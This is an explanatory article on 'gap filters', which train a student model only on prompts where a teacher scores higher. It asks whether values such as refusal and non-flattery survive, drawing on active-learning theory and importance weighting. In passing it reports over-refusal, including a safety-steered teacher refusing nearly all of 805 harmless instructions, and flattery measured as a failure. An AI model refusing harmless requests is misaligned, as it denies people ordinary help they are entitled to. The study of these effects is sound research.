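# Training a Student Model Only Where It Falls Short of Its Teacher: Which Values Survive

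## How the filter works and what it removes

A gap filter selects the prompts used to train a language model. Developers have a model they want to improve, the student, and a model whose answers they want it to move towards, the teacher. They also have more prompts than they want to pay for, so they let both models answer and score the answers. The filter keeps a prompt only if the teacher's score exceeds the student's by more than a set threshold, which removes the prompts on which the student already does about as well. This raises the question of what happens to the student's good behaviour on the prompts that were removed.

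Removing prompts the student already handles well makes sense for long division, but less clearly for values. A value here is a disposition that shows in behaviour across many prompts, such as honesty under pressure, and implies nothing about inner states. Training adjusts weights that many behaviours share, so training on flattery can also change how the model handles a request for a bomb recipe. If the filter has removed every prompt about bombs because the student already refused them, no example in the training data will restore the refusal if it weakens. It may never weaken, but this should be measured rather than assumed.

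### Teachers, students and judges

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers add post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

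In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce examples of good answers to prompts, token by token. A person or a teacher model can write these answers.

Preference training needs comparisons, in which someone marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, these comparisons are used to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. It needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop, as the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

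Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's output. In the older form, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a post-training system, identifies a weakness in this method, which is that the student would rarely write such text itself. Once the student has made an error of its own, the teacher's answer doesn't show how to continue from there, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer instead, and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student chose. Training then raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of the rest.

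The usual measure of distance between the two models here is the KL divergence. If the student gives the possible next tokens the probabilities S(a) and the teacher gives them T(a), then

D(S‖T) = Σ S(a) log( S(a) / T(a) ),

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If only two tokens are possible, and the student puts 0.8 on one of them where the teacher puts 0.2, the divergence is about 0.83. Swapping S and T gives a different measure in general, and researchers use both.

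The teacher is the model whose answers or token probabilities set the training target, and the student, or target model, is the one whose weights change. The teacher is often a bigger and better model, but it need not be. *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) lists other uses of on-policy distillation, including merging several specialised teachers into one model and recovering abilities a model acquired earlier in training. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with extra text in its prompt that pushes it towards refusing harmful requests.

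The judge that scores the two answers can be a person, a program that checks a sum, a reward model, or a language model with marking instructions. Language-model judges are popular because they scale, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the resulting preferences may inherit the judge's biases. This matters for a gap filter because the judge's scores determine which prompts the student trains on and, in preference training, may also determine which answer wins.

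### The procedure, step by step

1. Draw a prompt x from the pool.
2. Collect an answer from the teacher and an answer from the student, or several from each.
3. Have the judge score them, averaging if there are several.
4. Take the gap, g(x) = teacher's score − student's score.
5. Keep x if g(x) is greater than the threshold τ. Otherwise drop it.
6. Train the student on the prompts that remain.

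Any of the training methods above can follow the filter. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answer. Preference training can use the two existing answers as a pair. In on-policy distillation, the student answers the kept prompts again and the teacher scores the tokens.

Rules of this kind are in use. *Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold at one point on a judge's scale, and *Agentic-OPD* (Bian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps a problem whenever the teacher's success rate is higher than the student's. *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2025) uses a looser method to train a Russian-language model. It collects solutions to reasoning problems from both a teacher and a student, then filters them with a reward model.

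The sign of the gap in step 4 shows which model did better. The filter needs a judge to determine this, because keeping the prompts on which the two models' token probabilities differ most would be a poor way to find where the student fell short. *DiffGate* (2026) compared a student with 1.7 billion parameters to a teacher with 8 billion and found that their average disagreement was almost the same on the student's correct mathematics answers as on its wrong ones. The largest differences often fell on ordinary words.

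Step 2 is partly random because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries. Each prompt has a selection probability, which is the chance that the filter keeps it. (One divided by that probability is the importance weight, which statisticians use to make a selected sample represent the whole pool.) If a student gives way to a manipulative request once in a hundred tries and the teacher never does, the filter has a 1% chance of detecting the lapse with one answer from each model. With eight answers from each and a threshold of zero, the chance is about 8%. The filter will therefore usually remove the prompt as one the student has mastered, though a 99% success rate that is close enough to mastery for arithmetic is too low for some values.

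### Why developers filter

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested a related way to cut the cost of training and of running the teacher. Student agents answered questions or carried out household tasks in a text world, and the teacher took over only where the student's own attempt had failed. One of the two cost measures fell by 30.4% on one task and 41.5% on the other, and the second measure fell by roughly half. Accuracy on the question-answering task dropped by about half a percentage point.

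Another argument for the filter is that a student has little to learn from questions on which it already matches its teacher. The best evidence comes from *DeltaPrompts* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 139,000 questions about charts and documents, drew 16 answers to each from a teacher and from a student, and compared the final answers. On up to 69% of the questions, the two models produced the same spread of answers. *DeltaPrompts* then ran on-policy distillation on matched sets of 500 to 10,000 questions. Any set of 500 raised the student's score by about one point. Larger sets kept improving the score if the models' answers to the questions differed, but added almost nothing if they didn't, even at 10,000 questions.

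That is a fairly strong case for dropping prompts where the student and teacher agree, if the aim is a better chart reader. But the study's measure counts any difference in answers, including those where the student is right and the teacher wrong, so it is similar to the gap filter but not the same rule. Filtering also made the questions less varied, lowering a diversity score for the existing data from about 142 to 108. Jung and colleagues took this as a sign that the student's failures came from a narrow set of weaknesses, so they generated new questions instead of relying on the filtered ones.

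The filter requires extra computation before training, because both models must answer each prompt to determine whether to drop it. In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers from each model on 7,496 mathematics problems, or nearly 120,000 answers per teacher–student pair. Filtering then shortened training from 118 steps to about 91, 51 and 27 for students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. With an otherwise unchanged distillation method, it also lowered average accuracy by 1.3 to 5.6 points. This loss may come from the shorter training rather than from which problems were removed.

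### The four cases, and what falls outside them

Two models and one judge give four possible outcomes for a prompt. With scores out of ten and a threshold of one point, they might look like this:

| Case | Teacher | Student | Gap | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both good | 9 | 9 | 0 | drops |
| Teacher better | 9 | 5 | 4 | keeps |
| Student better | 5 | 9 | −4 | drops |
| Both bad | 3 | 3 | 0 | drops |

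Only the prompts on which the teacher is better reach the student.

Chen and colleagues counted these outcomes for mathematics. With the 0.6-billion-parameter student, the teacher did better on 77% of the problems, the student did better on 4%, and the two tied on 19%. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the figures were 44%, 8% and 49%. The filter therefore removes more when the student is better. The ties include both joint successes and joint failures, and the figures don't separate them. The counts also cover only mathematics, and a student that has already been through safety training might tie with its teacher far more often on refusals than on competition problems.

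When both answers are good, the prompt is an example of a shared behaviour, meaning one on which student and teacher already score about equally well. The filter removes these prompts from training because they show what the student does right. Most of the worry about values concerns these prompts.

The filter drops prompts where the student already does better than the teacher, so that the student doesn't learn from worse answers. Such prompts are not rare when the training concerns values. *SafeSteer* (2026) tested a teacher that had been steered towards safety on 805 harmless instructions, and it refused nearly all of them, while the student did not. A judge that penalizes needless refusal would score the student higher on nearly all of these prompts, and the filter would rightly drop them. A judge that rewards caution above everything else could score the teacher higher on the same prompts,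 and the filter would then keep them.

When both models answer a prompt badly, the student has little to learn from the teacher, so the prompt is of little use for distillation. But the gap is zero whether both models scored nine or both scored three. Human assessors in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), who compared versions of a model trained on differently curated data, could record "both-fail" as a separate verdict. A gap filter doesn't make this distinction, so unless developers also look at the raw scores, they will discard prompts that reveal a shared failing along with those both models answer well.

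Some behaviours fall in none of the four cases because the comparison never reveals them. A behaviour is unsurfaced if no prompt in the pool elicits it or if the judge does not register it. For example, if every prompt is a single question, no score reflects what the student does in the fortieth turn of a conversation with a distressed user. If the judge scores only accuracy, and the two models' answers are equally accurate but one flatters the user shamelessly, the gap is zero and the filter removes the prompt, even though the models differ a great deal. Lowering the threshold would not help in either situation.

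### A pool of 10,000 prompts

The table uses an invented pool of 6,000 prompts on refusing harmful requests, 3,900 on not flattering users, and 100 on admitting mistakes. The student is already good at refusing and does worse than the teacher on only 2% of those prompts. It does worse on 40% of the flattery prompts and 20% of the prompts about mistakes. The example assumes that the judge makes no errors and that every case of "worse" clears the threshold. The last row shows a behaviour for which nobody wrote any prompts.

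| Behaviour | Prompts in pool | Student worse | Prompts kept | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing harmful requests | 6,000 | 2% | 120 | 60% | 7.1% |
| Not flattering users | 3,900 | 40% | 1,560 | 39% | 91.8% |
| Admitting its own mistakes | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1% | 1.2% |
| Letting a user end the conversation | 0 | – | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The filter keeps 1,700 prompts, or 17% of the pool. A behaviour's new share is its old share multiplied by its own keep rate and divided by 17%. Refusal has a keep rate of 2%, so its share falls from 60% to 60 × 2/17, or about 7.1%. The training set was mostly about refusing harm and is now almost entirely about flattery. This unplanned shift results from where the student happened to be weak.

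Shares alone can mislead. The share of examples that show admitting mistakes rises slightly after filtering, but only 20 of them remain, and the student has to learn from these a disposition that ought to hold in coding, medicine and family arguments. The fourth behaviour has no examples even before filtering, so no threshold setting can raise its share above zero.

The filter also dropped 5,880 refusal prompts as "student not worse". That label covers cases where both responses are good, the student's is better, or both are bad, so the count doesn't show how many of the prompts drew a good refusal. A developer who wanted to preserve refusal behaviour could return some of the good refusals to training as anchor data, which are examples of shared behaviour included to keep it from changing.

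Real judges do make errors, and here the errors pile up where the student is best. Suppose the judge wrongly reports a gap on 1% of the prompts that should go. For refusal, that adds about 59 prompts to the 120 real ones, so a third of the surviving refusal data is there by mistake. For flattery, it adds about 23 to 1,560, which hardly matters. (The stray refusal prompts might even do some good, as accidental anchor data, if the teacher's answers to them are sound.)

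Does a change in the mix change the model? Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, tested this for other selection rules, and measured refusals and flattery directly. They write the effect of selection as a correction to the pool's average. If example i has an attribute aᵢ (say, 1 if it contains a refusal and 0 if not) and receives a share wᵢ of the training, then

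average after selection = average in the pool + Σ (wᵢ − 1/N) aᵢ,

where N is the size of the pool. The correction disappears only if the selection rule is unrelated to the attribute. In the invented pool, each kept prompt has a weight of 1/1,700 and each dropped prompt has zero, and the formula takes refusal from 0.60 to 0.071, as before.

Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on different selections from a pool of about 300,000 examples, each containing 10% of the pool's tokens. The model refused 81.2% of harmful requests after training on a random selection, 76.9% after training on the examples it had predicted worst, and 85.1% after training on examples chosen by a quality score. With the quality score, it also refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 9.6% with random selection. The rate of errors from agreeing with users' false premises or leading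 opinions was 24.7% with random selection, 28.5% with the worst-predicted examples, and 26.8% with the quality score. The two non-random selections scored within 0.8 points of each other on ordinary tasks, so a developer who checked only task scores would have missed these differences.

None of those rules was a gap filter. The closest was picking the examples that a model predicts worst, which also concentrates training on the model's weak points but uses no second model and no judge to compare answers. The experiment shows that selection alone can change refusal and flattery by several points when the base model and the amount of training are held fixed. It does not show how much a gap filter would change them, or in which direction.

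Two questions remain about the student in the invented pool. Before training, it refused harmful requests about as well as its teacher on 98% of the prompts. Does it still refuse them as well after training on a set that was nine-tenths about flattery? And if the teacher reliably lets users end a conversation, but no prompt raised the matter, does the student pick up any of that disposition from answers about other subjects?

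## Active learning: when skipping agreed examples is safe

Active learning, which is older than the fine-tuning of language models, deals with a version of this problem. A program has plenty of unlabelled examples, such as recordings of speech, but someone must pay a person to label each one. The program chooses which examples to have labelled, and a good rule skips those whose labels the program can already work out. Some of these rules come with proofs that skipping does no harm. A gap filter skips prompts for a similar reason, but it may not meet the assumptions behind those proofs.

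### Hypotheses that still fit

Suppose every example is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label is negative below some cut-off and positive at or above it. Each possible cut-off is a hypothesis. If the example at 0.3 is negative and the one at 0.6 is positive, the cut-off must be above 0.3 and no higher than 0.6. The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit all the labels seen so far.

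Labelling an example at 0.8 would be a waste, because every remaining cut-off makes it positive. A label at 0.45 rules out half of the remaining cut-offs, whether it is positive or negative. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* estimates that a problem of this kind that needs a million randomly chosen labels needs only about 20 when each label is chosen to halve the remaining cut-offs.

Most hypotheses are more complicated than a cut-off, and nobody can compute which example would split their version space in half. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky instead trained an even number of students on the same labelled examples, drawing each student at random from the version space, and looked for an example that half of the students labelled positive and the other half negative. The teacher then supplied the correct label, and the students trained again with that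 example included. As the committee grows, each label comes closer to halving the version space. In their two toy problems, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels, and much more slowly when the examples were random. But disagreements become rarer as the students improve, so each new example takes longer to find.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved that a committee of just two students also makes error fall exponentially, provided that the information gained from its queries stays above some fixed minimum. But the committee picks examples by comparing its students with each other, and the teacher answers only after an example is picked, whereas a gap filter compares the student with the teacher.

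### When skipping loses nothing

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) proposes a more cautious rule. The learner skips an example if all hypotheses in the version space agree on its label, and otherwise requests the label. The examples on which they disagree form the disagreement region.

The rule assumes that the labels contain no errors and that some hypothesis, h*, is right about every example. The argument for skipping then takes three steps:

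1. A correct label can never rule out h*, so h* stays in the version space.
2. If every hypothesis in the version space gives an example the same label, h* gives it that label too, so the label is correct.
3. Requesting that label would therefore rule out no hypothesis.

Skipping agreed examples leaves exactly the same version space as labelling everything. Cohn and colleagues also bound the error. A hypothesis in the version space can be wrong only inside the disagreement region, so if 3% of random examples fall there, its error rate is at most 3%.

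The second step requires all the remaining hypotheses to agree, so checking only one of them is not enough. Cohn and colleagues illustrated this with a neural network, treating it as uncertain wherever its output lay between 0.1 and 0.9. The positive examples occupied two separate areas, and the initial random sample included none from the second. After ten rounds, the queries had concentrated on the first area and missed the second completely. The network was wrong about the second area but confident, so the rule did not request labels there.

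### How a group goes missing

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The data lie on a line in four groups, and the hypotheses are again cut-offs. The learner labels a few random examples, fits a cut-off, requests the label of the example nearest to it, and repeats. (The labels inside the third group follow from the two error rates that they report.)

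| Group, left to right | Share of data | Correct label | Error of the cut-off found | Error of the best cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45% | negative | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 5% | positive | 5% | 0 |
| Third | 5% | left half negative, right half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 45% | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

Most of the data lie in the two outer groups, so a small starting sample may well come entirely from them. The first cut-off then falls near the middle of the line, in the third group. The learner requests labels for the examples nearest the cut-off, and these are always in the third group too. It settles on the point where the labels in that group change, and never requests a label from the second group, which it wrongly takes to be negative. Its error is 5%, twice that of the best cut-off, and more labels won't reduce it. A starting sample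 of ten examples misses the second group about 60% of the time.

The same thing happens with real documents. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, call it the missed cluster effect. They report that after 100 rounds of active learning on Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in clusters the learner had missed. In one category, a classifier trained on all the labelled documents found 77% of the relevant ones, while one trained through 200 rounds of active learning found 54%. Of the documents the second classifier picked, 83% were relevant, so anyone who checked only those would have thought it fairly good. The finding about missed clusters came from their earlier paper, *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006), which also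 gave evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the bias and identify which classes a classifier has learned.

A learner can pick up a group it has been missing by accident, when an example chosen for another reason also contains that group. In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) trained programs to find names in text. They built one collection in which a common kind of name and a rarer kind never shared a sentence, and started the learner on sentences that contained neither. It ignored the rarer kind for over 4,000 tokens when it chose single tokens to label, and for almost 30,000 when it chose whole sentences. In two ordinary collections, though, 26% and 31% of the sentences with the common kind also contained the rarer kind, so a sentence chosen for one often brought in the other. Similarly, a prompt that the gap filter keeps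 because the student flattered the user might also call for a refusal. How often this happens depends on how the developers wrote the prompts.

### What changes when no hypothesis is perfect

The cautious rule can also fail on the four groups, because no cut-off labels all of them correctly. Suppose the starting sample comes from the outer groups and further examples arrive in random order. If an example from the second group arrives before any from the left half of the third, its positive label rules out the cut-offs to its right, and the learner ends up at the best cut-off. If an example from the left half of the third group arrives first, its negative label rules out every cut-off to its left, including the best one. The remaining cut-offs all label the second group negative, so the rule always skips it. The second group is twice as large as the left half of the third, so the rule fails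 in one run out of three.

A learner working with such data must not discard a hypothesis over a single error. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) describes Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford's A-squared algorithm (2006) as the first with a rigorous analysis for this case, and gives a simpler version of it. In each phase of this version, A-squared requests labels for a random subset of the disagreement region. For each example in the region, it then fits the best hypothesis that labels the example positive and the best that labels it negative. It removes the example from the region only if one of these has a clearly higher error. If more than half of the region remains, A-squared doubles the size of the subset and repeats the phase.

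The algorithm that Dasgupta and colleagues themselves propose keeps two lists. List T holds the examples whose labels it has requested. List S holds the skipped examples, each with a label that the algorithm has inferred. When a new example arrives, the algorithm does the following:

1. Fit a hypothesis that makes the example positive, agrees with every label in S and makes as few errors as possible on T. Fit another that makes the example negative, under the same conditions.
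2. Measure the error rates of the two fits, e₊ and e₋, on S and T together.
3. If the rates differ by more than a margin Δ, add the example to S with the label from the better fit. Otherwise, request its label and add it to T.

The margin is

Δ = β² + β(√e₊ + √e₋),

where β shrinks as examples accumulate, and is larger for more flexible kinds of hypothesis. Suppose that e₊ is 0.09 and e₋ is 0.04, a difference of 0.05. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.06, so the algorithm requests the label. Once β has fallen to 0.05, the margin is about 0.028, and the same difference is enough to infer that the example is negative.

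Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best hypothesis agrees with every label in S throughout, and that the final error approaches the lowest any hypothesis can reach. The algorithm never needs many more labels than ordinary training would. In one simulated run with 10% of the labels flipped at random, it requested 2,141 labels for 10,000 examples.

Some of the inferred labels will be wrong, because even the best hypothesis makes mistakes. Dasgupta explains that this doesn't affect the choice between hypotheses, because all the remaining ones agree with every inferred label. Suppose two of them make 4 and 6 errors on the requested labels, and 10 of the inferred labels are wrong. Measured against the correct labels for all the examples, they would make 14 and 16 errors, so the first would still make two fewer.

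Skipping an example therefore saves the effort of obtaining its label, but the example remains in the data, and every later hypothesis has to agree with that label.

### Two models in place of a version space

A gap filter is safer than these learners in one respect. It collects answers from both models on every prompt in the pool, so it can't overlook a group of prompts because the student is confidently wrong about them. If the teacher handles such a group better and the judge detects the difference, the filter keeps it. The filter can still miss a group that isn't in the pool.

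But the filter compares only the original student and the teacher, and training produces a third model. Even if the first two both refuse to help with a bomb, the trained student might not refuse after a thousand updates on flattery prompts. The cautious rule's argument applies only if every model that training might produce would also refuse, and no developer can check them all.

Cohn and colleagues considered what to do when a learner can only approximate the disagreement region. If the approximation is too large, the learner requests some labels it doesn't need but misses no useful examples. If it is too small, the learner must take few examples each round and vary which part of the region it samples, so that it eventually covers the whole region. Disagreement between two models generally gives a region that is too small, since other possible students would differ elsewhere. A filter that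 runs once, with one student and one teacher, never samples the rest of the region.

Agreement between the student and teacher is also weaker evidence that a label is correct. Under the cautious rule, a unanimous label is correct because the perfect hypothesis is among those that agree. The student and teacher may both be imperfect, so they may agree on a wrong answer. At most, one could show that the student stays as good as its teacher on the skipped prompts.

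### Selecting on prompts and selecting on answers

Active learners decide whether to request a label before they see it. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), the probability of requesting a label depends on the example and on earlier labels, and the weights that correct for the selection use that same probability. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021), the choice can depend on the pool and on what the learner has already sampled, but not on the labels of examples it hasn't sampled. Such rules change which examples appear in training but not the relation between an example and its label.

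A gap filter decides after both models have answered, and this can change how the teacher appears to respond to a given prompt. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and let s(x, y) be the chance that the filter keeps the prompt when it does. Among the kept examples, the probability of answer y is

p(y | x, kept) = p(y|x) s(x, y) / Σ p(y′|x) s(x, y′),

with the sum running over all possible answers y′. If s depends only on the prompt, it cancels out and the teacher's answers keep their usual proportions. If s depends on the answer, they don't.

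Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job. The teacher gives balanced advice 80% of the time, which the judge scores at 7, and a confident recommendation 20% of the time, which scores 9. The student's answer always scores 6, and the filter's threshold is a gap of 2. The filter therefore drops the prompt when the teacher gives balanced advice (a gap of 1) and keeps it when the teacher gives a confident recommendation (a gap of 3). If the student then trains on the teacher answers that the filter compared, every example it gets for this prompt is a confident recommendation, even though the teacher gives one only 20% of the time.

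Judge errors have a similar effect. When the judge scores an answer too high, its prompt is more likely to pass the filter, so the surviving answers are on average somewhat worse than their scores indicate. Scoring several answers to each prompt and averaging the scores reduces both problems.

On-policy distillation avoids the distortion because the teacher scores fresh answers from the student exactly as it would without a filter. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer could get the same benefit by sampling a fresh answer from the teacher for each kept prompt. Neither method restores the original mix of prompts.

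### A student with nothing to hold it in place

Ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent of list S, so the student can change its behaviour on the dropped prompts without any penalty.

In the example with four groups, suppose the student starts at the best cut-off, with an error of 2.5%, and the teacher labels everything correctly. The filter keeps only the left half of the third group, where the student is wrong and every example is negative. To fit these examples, the student's cut-off has to move right, at least to the middle of the third group. The student then labels the whole second group negative, although it used to label that group correctly. It now gets every kept example right, but its error on the full pool has doubled to 5%. Training on the full pool would have left the cut-off where it was. Treating the skipped examples as constraints would have done the same, because no cut-off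 can make the second group positive and the left half of the third negative.

This student has a single adjustable number, so it can't improve in one place without getting worse in another. A language model has billions, and could in principle learn the third group without disturbing the second. Farquhar and colleagues give some support for this. They found that selection bias harms simple models such as linear regression, where each example affects the whole fitted function. In large neural networks, an example mostly affects predictions near it, and correcting the bias during training could be useless or even harmful.

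But their work concerns how well a model predicts overall, and a model's average can improve while one behaviour gets worse. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, changing only the selection rule shifted refusals by several points. A large model may avoid the forced trade-off in the example, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't guarantee it.

One guarantee does carry over, but only for the first step of training. If the student and the teacher assign exactly the same token probabilities throughout their answers to a prompt, the KL divergence between them is at its minimum, so the prompt's expected gradient in on-policy distillation is zero. Dropping the prompt loses no training signal at that step. After some steps on other prompts, the student's probabilities may have moved, and training on the dropped prompt would then move them back toward the teacher's. Even the first-step guarantee requires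 identical probabilities, and equal scores from a judge are a much weaker condition because two quite different answers can both earn a 9.

The proofs that a learner will approach the best available hypothesis, and their limits on its final error, do not apply to a gap filter followed by ordinary fine-tuning. A weaker guarantee is possible for the dropped prompts if something, such as anchor data, keeps the student in agreement with the teacher on them. The filter already has the teacher's answers to these prompts, so it wouldn't have to infer them as an active learner does.

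Developers could also run the filter again between rounds of training, much as a committee looks for new disagreements after each label. They could reuse the teacher's answers, but the student would have to answer every prompt in the pool again. A refusal prompt would return to the training set if the student's answer had become worse than the teacher's by more than the threshold, but the filter would miss smaller declines.

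## Reweighting and random sampling as corrections

Running the filter again catches a behaviour only after it has degraded. A developer can instead keep a small random sample of the dropped prompts in training from the start, and give each one extra weight to represent those left out. Pollsters do something similar when they reach too few young people and count each young respondent more heavily. The correction is exact on average, but only if every prompt had some chance of being kept.

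### The weighted average and its condition

Let ℓᵢ be the student's loss on prompt i, a number that falls as the student gets closer to the training target. Training on a whole pool of N prompts would minimise the average loss,

L = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ.

Now suppose that prompt i stays in the training set with probability pᵢ, and let Qᵢ be 1 if it stays and 0 if it doesn't. The importance-weighted estimate of the average loss is

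L̂ = (1/N) Σ (Qᵢ / pᵢ) ℓᵢ.

Over many random selections, Qᵢ averages pᵢ. If pᵢ is above zero, the two cancel, so each term averages ℓᵢ and the whole estimate averages L, which makes it unbiased. The same holds for the gradient, so at any given step the weighted sample pulls the student, on average, in the same direction as the full pool would.

If pᵢ is zero, Qᵢ is always zero, so the prompt adds nothing to the estimate however large its loss. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate then falls short of L by the summed loss of all such prompts, divided by N. Once the prompts are scored, a hard threshold sets pᵢ to 0 for every dropped prompt and 1 for every kept one, so each kept prompt gets a weight of 1 and the weighting changes nothing. In the invented pool of 10,000 prompts, the student's loss on the 8,300 dropped ones could rise tenfold without changing the estimate.

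The developer can solve this by randomly keeping some of the prompts that fall below the threshold. The filter keeps every prompt that clears the threshold, with a weight of 1, and keeps each of the others with a probability of, say, 5% and a weight of 20. The randomness in the models' answers can't replace this sampling. It gives some prompts a small chance of passing the filter, but the developer doesn't know how small and so can't use it to set a weight.

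This also corrects the distortion in the teacher's answers. In the earlier example of a user asking whether to leave a job, the hard filter always dropped balanced advice. Balanced advice now has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.8, and a confident recommendation has an average weight of 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. These weights match the teacher's proportions.

### What 415 prompts can stand for

A random 5% sample of the 8,300 dropped prompts contains 415. On average, about 294 of these concern refusing harmful requests, 117 concern flattery and 4 concern admitting mistakes. If each sampled prompt gets a weight of 20, the sample counts as 8,300 prompts and the training mix matches the pool's again.

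Unequal weights make an average less precise, because a few heavy prompts can swing it. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 10,000² / (1,700 × 1² + 415 × 20²) ≈ 596.

The developer trains on 2,115 prompts and gets the precision of about 596. A lower weight on the 415 costs less precision, but restores less of the original mix:

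| Weight on each of the 415 | Refusing harm | Not flattering | Admitting mistakes | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (hard filter) | 7.1% | 91.8% | 1.2% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 19.6% | 79.3% | 1.1% | 2,115 |
| 5 | 42.1% | 56.8% | 1.1% | 1,180 |
| 20 (unbiased) | 60% | 39% | 1% | 596 |

The figure of 596 assumes that a prompt's loss is unrelated to its weight. If the student's loss is 1 on every kept prompt and 0.1 on every dropped one, a heavily weighted prompt has little effect on the average. The estimate of average loss then has a standard error of about 0.004, compared with 0.0065 for 2,115 prompts drawn at random from the whole pool. But the filter uses the judge's scores, while the training loss depends on token probabilities, so the loss on the dropped prompts may not be low, as the *DiffGate* comparison suggests.

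The correction is least reliable for rare behaviours. The student trains on 20 kept prompts about admitting mistakes and about 4 restored ones. Those 4 carry 80% of the weight, so the effective sample size is only about 6. The number of restored prompts also varies by chance. Two or six would not be unusual, and about one selection in sixty would include none. The behaviour that nobody wrote prompts for still has none, because weighting can restore only prompts that were in the pool.

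A random sample also brings back prompts that should stay dropped. If the student's answer was better than the teacher's, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answer at a weight of 20 would do considerable harm. The developer already has the scores, so can sample only from the dropped prompts on which both models did well. The estimate is then unbiased for the prompts worth learning from, which is probably a better target than the whole pool.

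### Setting the probability for each example

Five percent was an arbitrary choice. Beygelzimer and colleagues proposed a way to choose the probability separately for each example, and proved how well the resulting learner does. Their learner meets unlabelled examples one at a time:

1. Calculate a probability p from the new example and the history so far.
2. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability p.
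3. On heads, request the label and store the example with a weight of 1/p. On tails, skip it.
4. Fit the hypothesis with the lowest weighted loss on the stored examples.

Their first theorem holds for any way of choosing p, provided that it never falls below some minimum, p_min. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the learner has |H| hypotheses to choose from, and that it has met T examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated loss of every hypothesis lies within

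(√2 / p_min) × √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T )

of its true loss. This margin shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the learner eventually finds the best available hypothesis even if none is perfect.

The theorem guarantees little at practical sizes, though. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the margin is 0.046 if the learner requests every label. If the minimum probability of requesting a label is 5%, the margin is 0.92, which is almost useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.046 would take 400 times as many examples. This is a worst-case bound and actual errors are usually much smaller, but fine-tuning a language model involves vastly more than 1,000 hypotheses.

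Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a rule for choosing p. The learner discards hypotheses whose weighted loss is clearly worse than the best so far. For a new example, it sets p to the largest difference in loss that any possible label would produce between two of the remaining hypotheses. If a positive label would give one hypothesis a loss of 0.7 and another a loss of 0.1, and no other pair or label gives a larger difference, the learner requests the example's label with probability 0.6.

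This rule can set p to zero without harm, despite the condition for an unbiased estimate, because it does so only when all the remaining hypotheses would have the same loss on the example, whatever its label. Leaving the example out shifts all their loss estimates equally, so it can't change which hypothesis has the lowest estimate. With high probability, the best hypothesis survives every round of discarding, and the loss of the learner's final choice approaches that of the best. The exception for p = 0 doesn't apply to a gap filter, which checks for agreement between only two models.

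When distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s, a learner using the rule did about as well as one trained on all the labels, but requested fewer than a third of them. With a simpler version of the rule, which set a minimum probability of 10%, the learner requested between 40% and 82% of the labels on five standard datasets. Its error ranged from 3.1 percentage points below that of ordinary training to 0.8 points above. These experiments used linear classifiers and decision trees.

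Correct weights don't make a selected sample as good as a random one for every purpose. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, let one kind of classifier choose the examples and then trained another kind on them. On an artificial dataset with a sparse ring of outliers, the second classifier had an error of 4.2% when trained on the weighted selection from 500 available examples, and 2.8% when trained on random ones. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier had distorted the second classifier. They had to tune the dataset to get this result, but on real datasets, too, removing the weights sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

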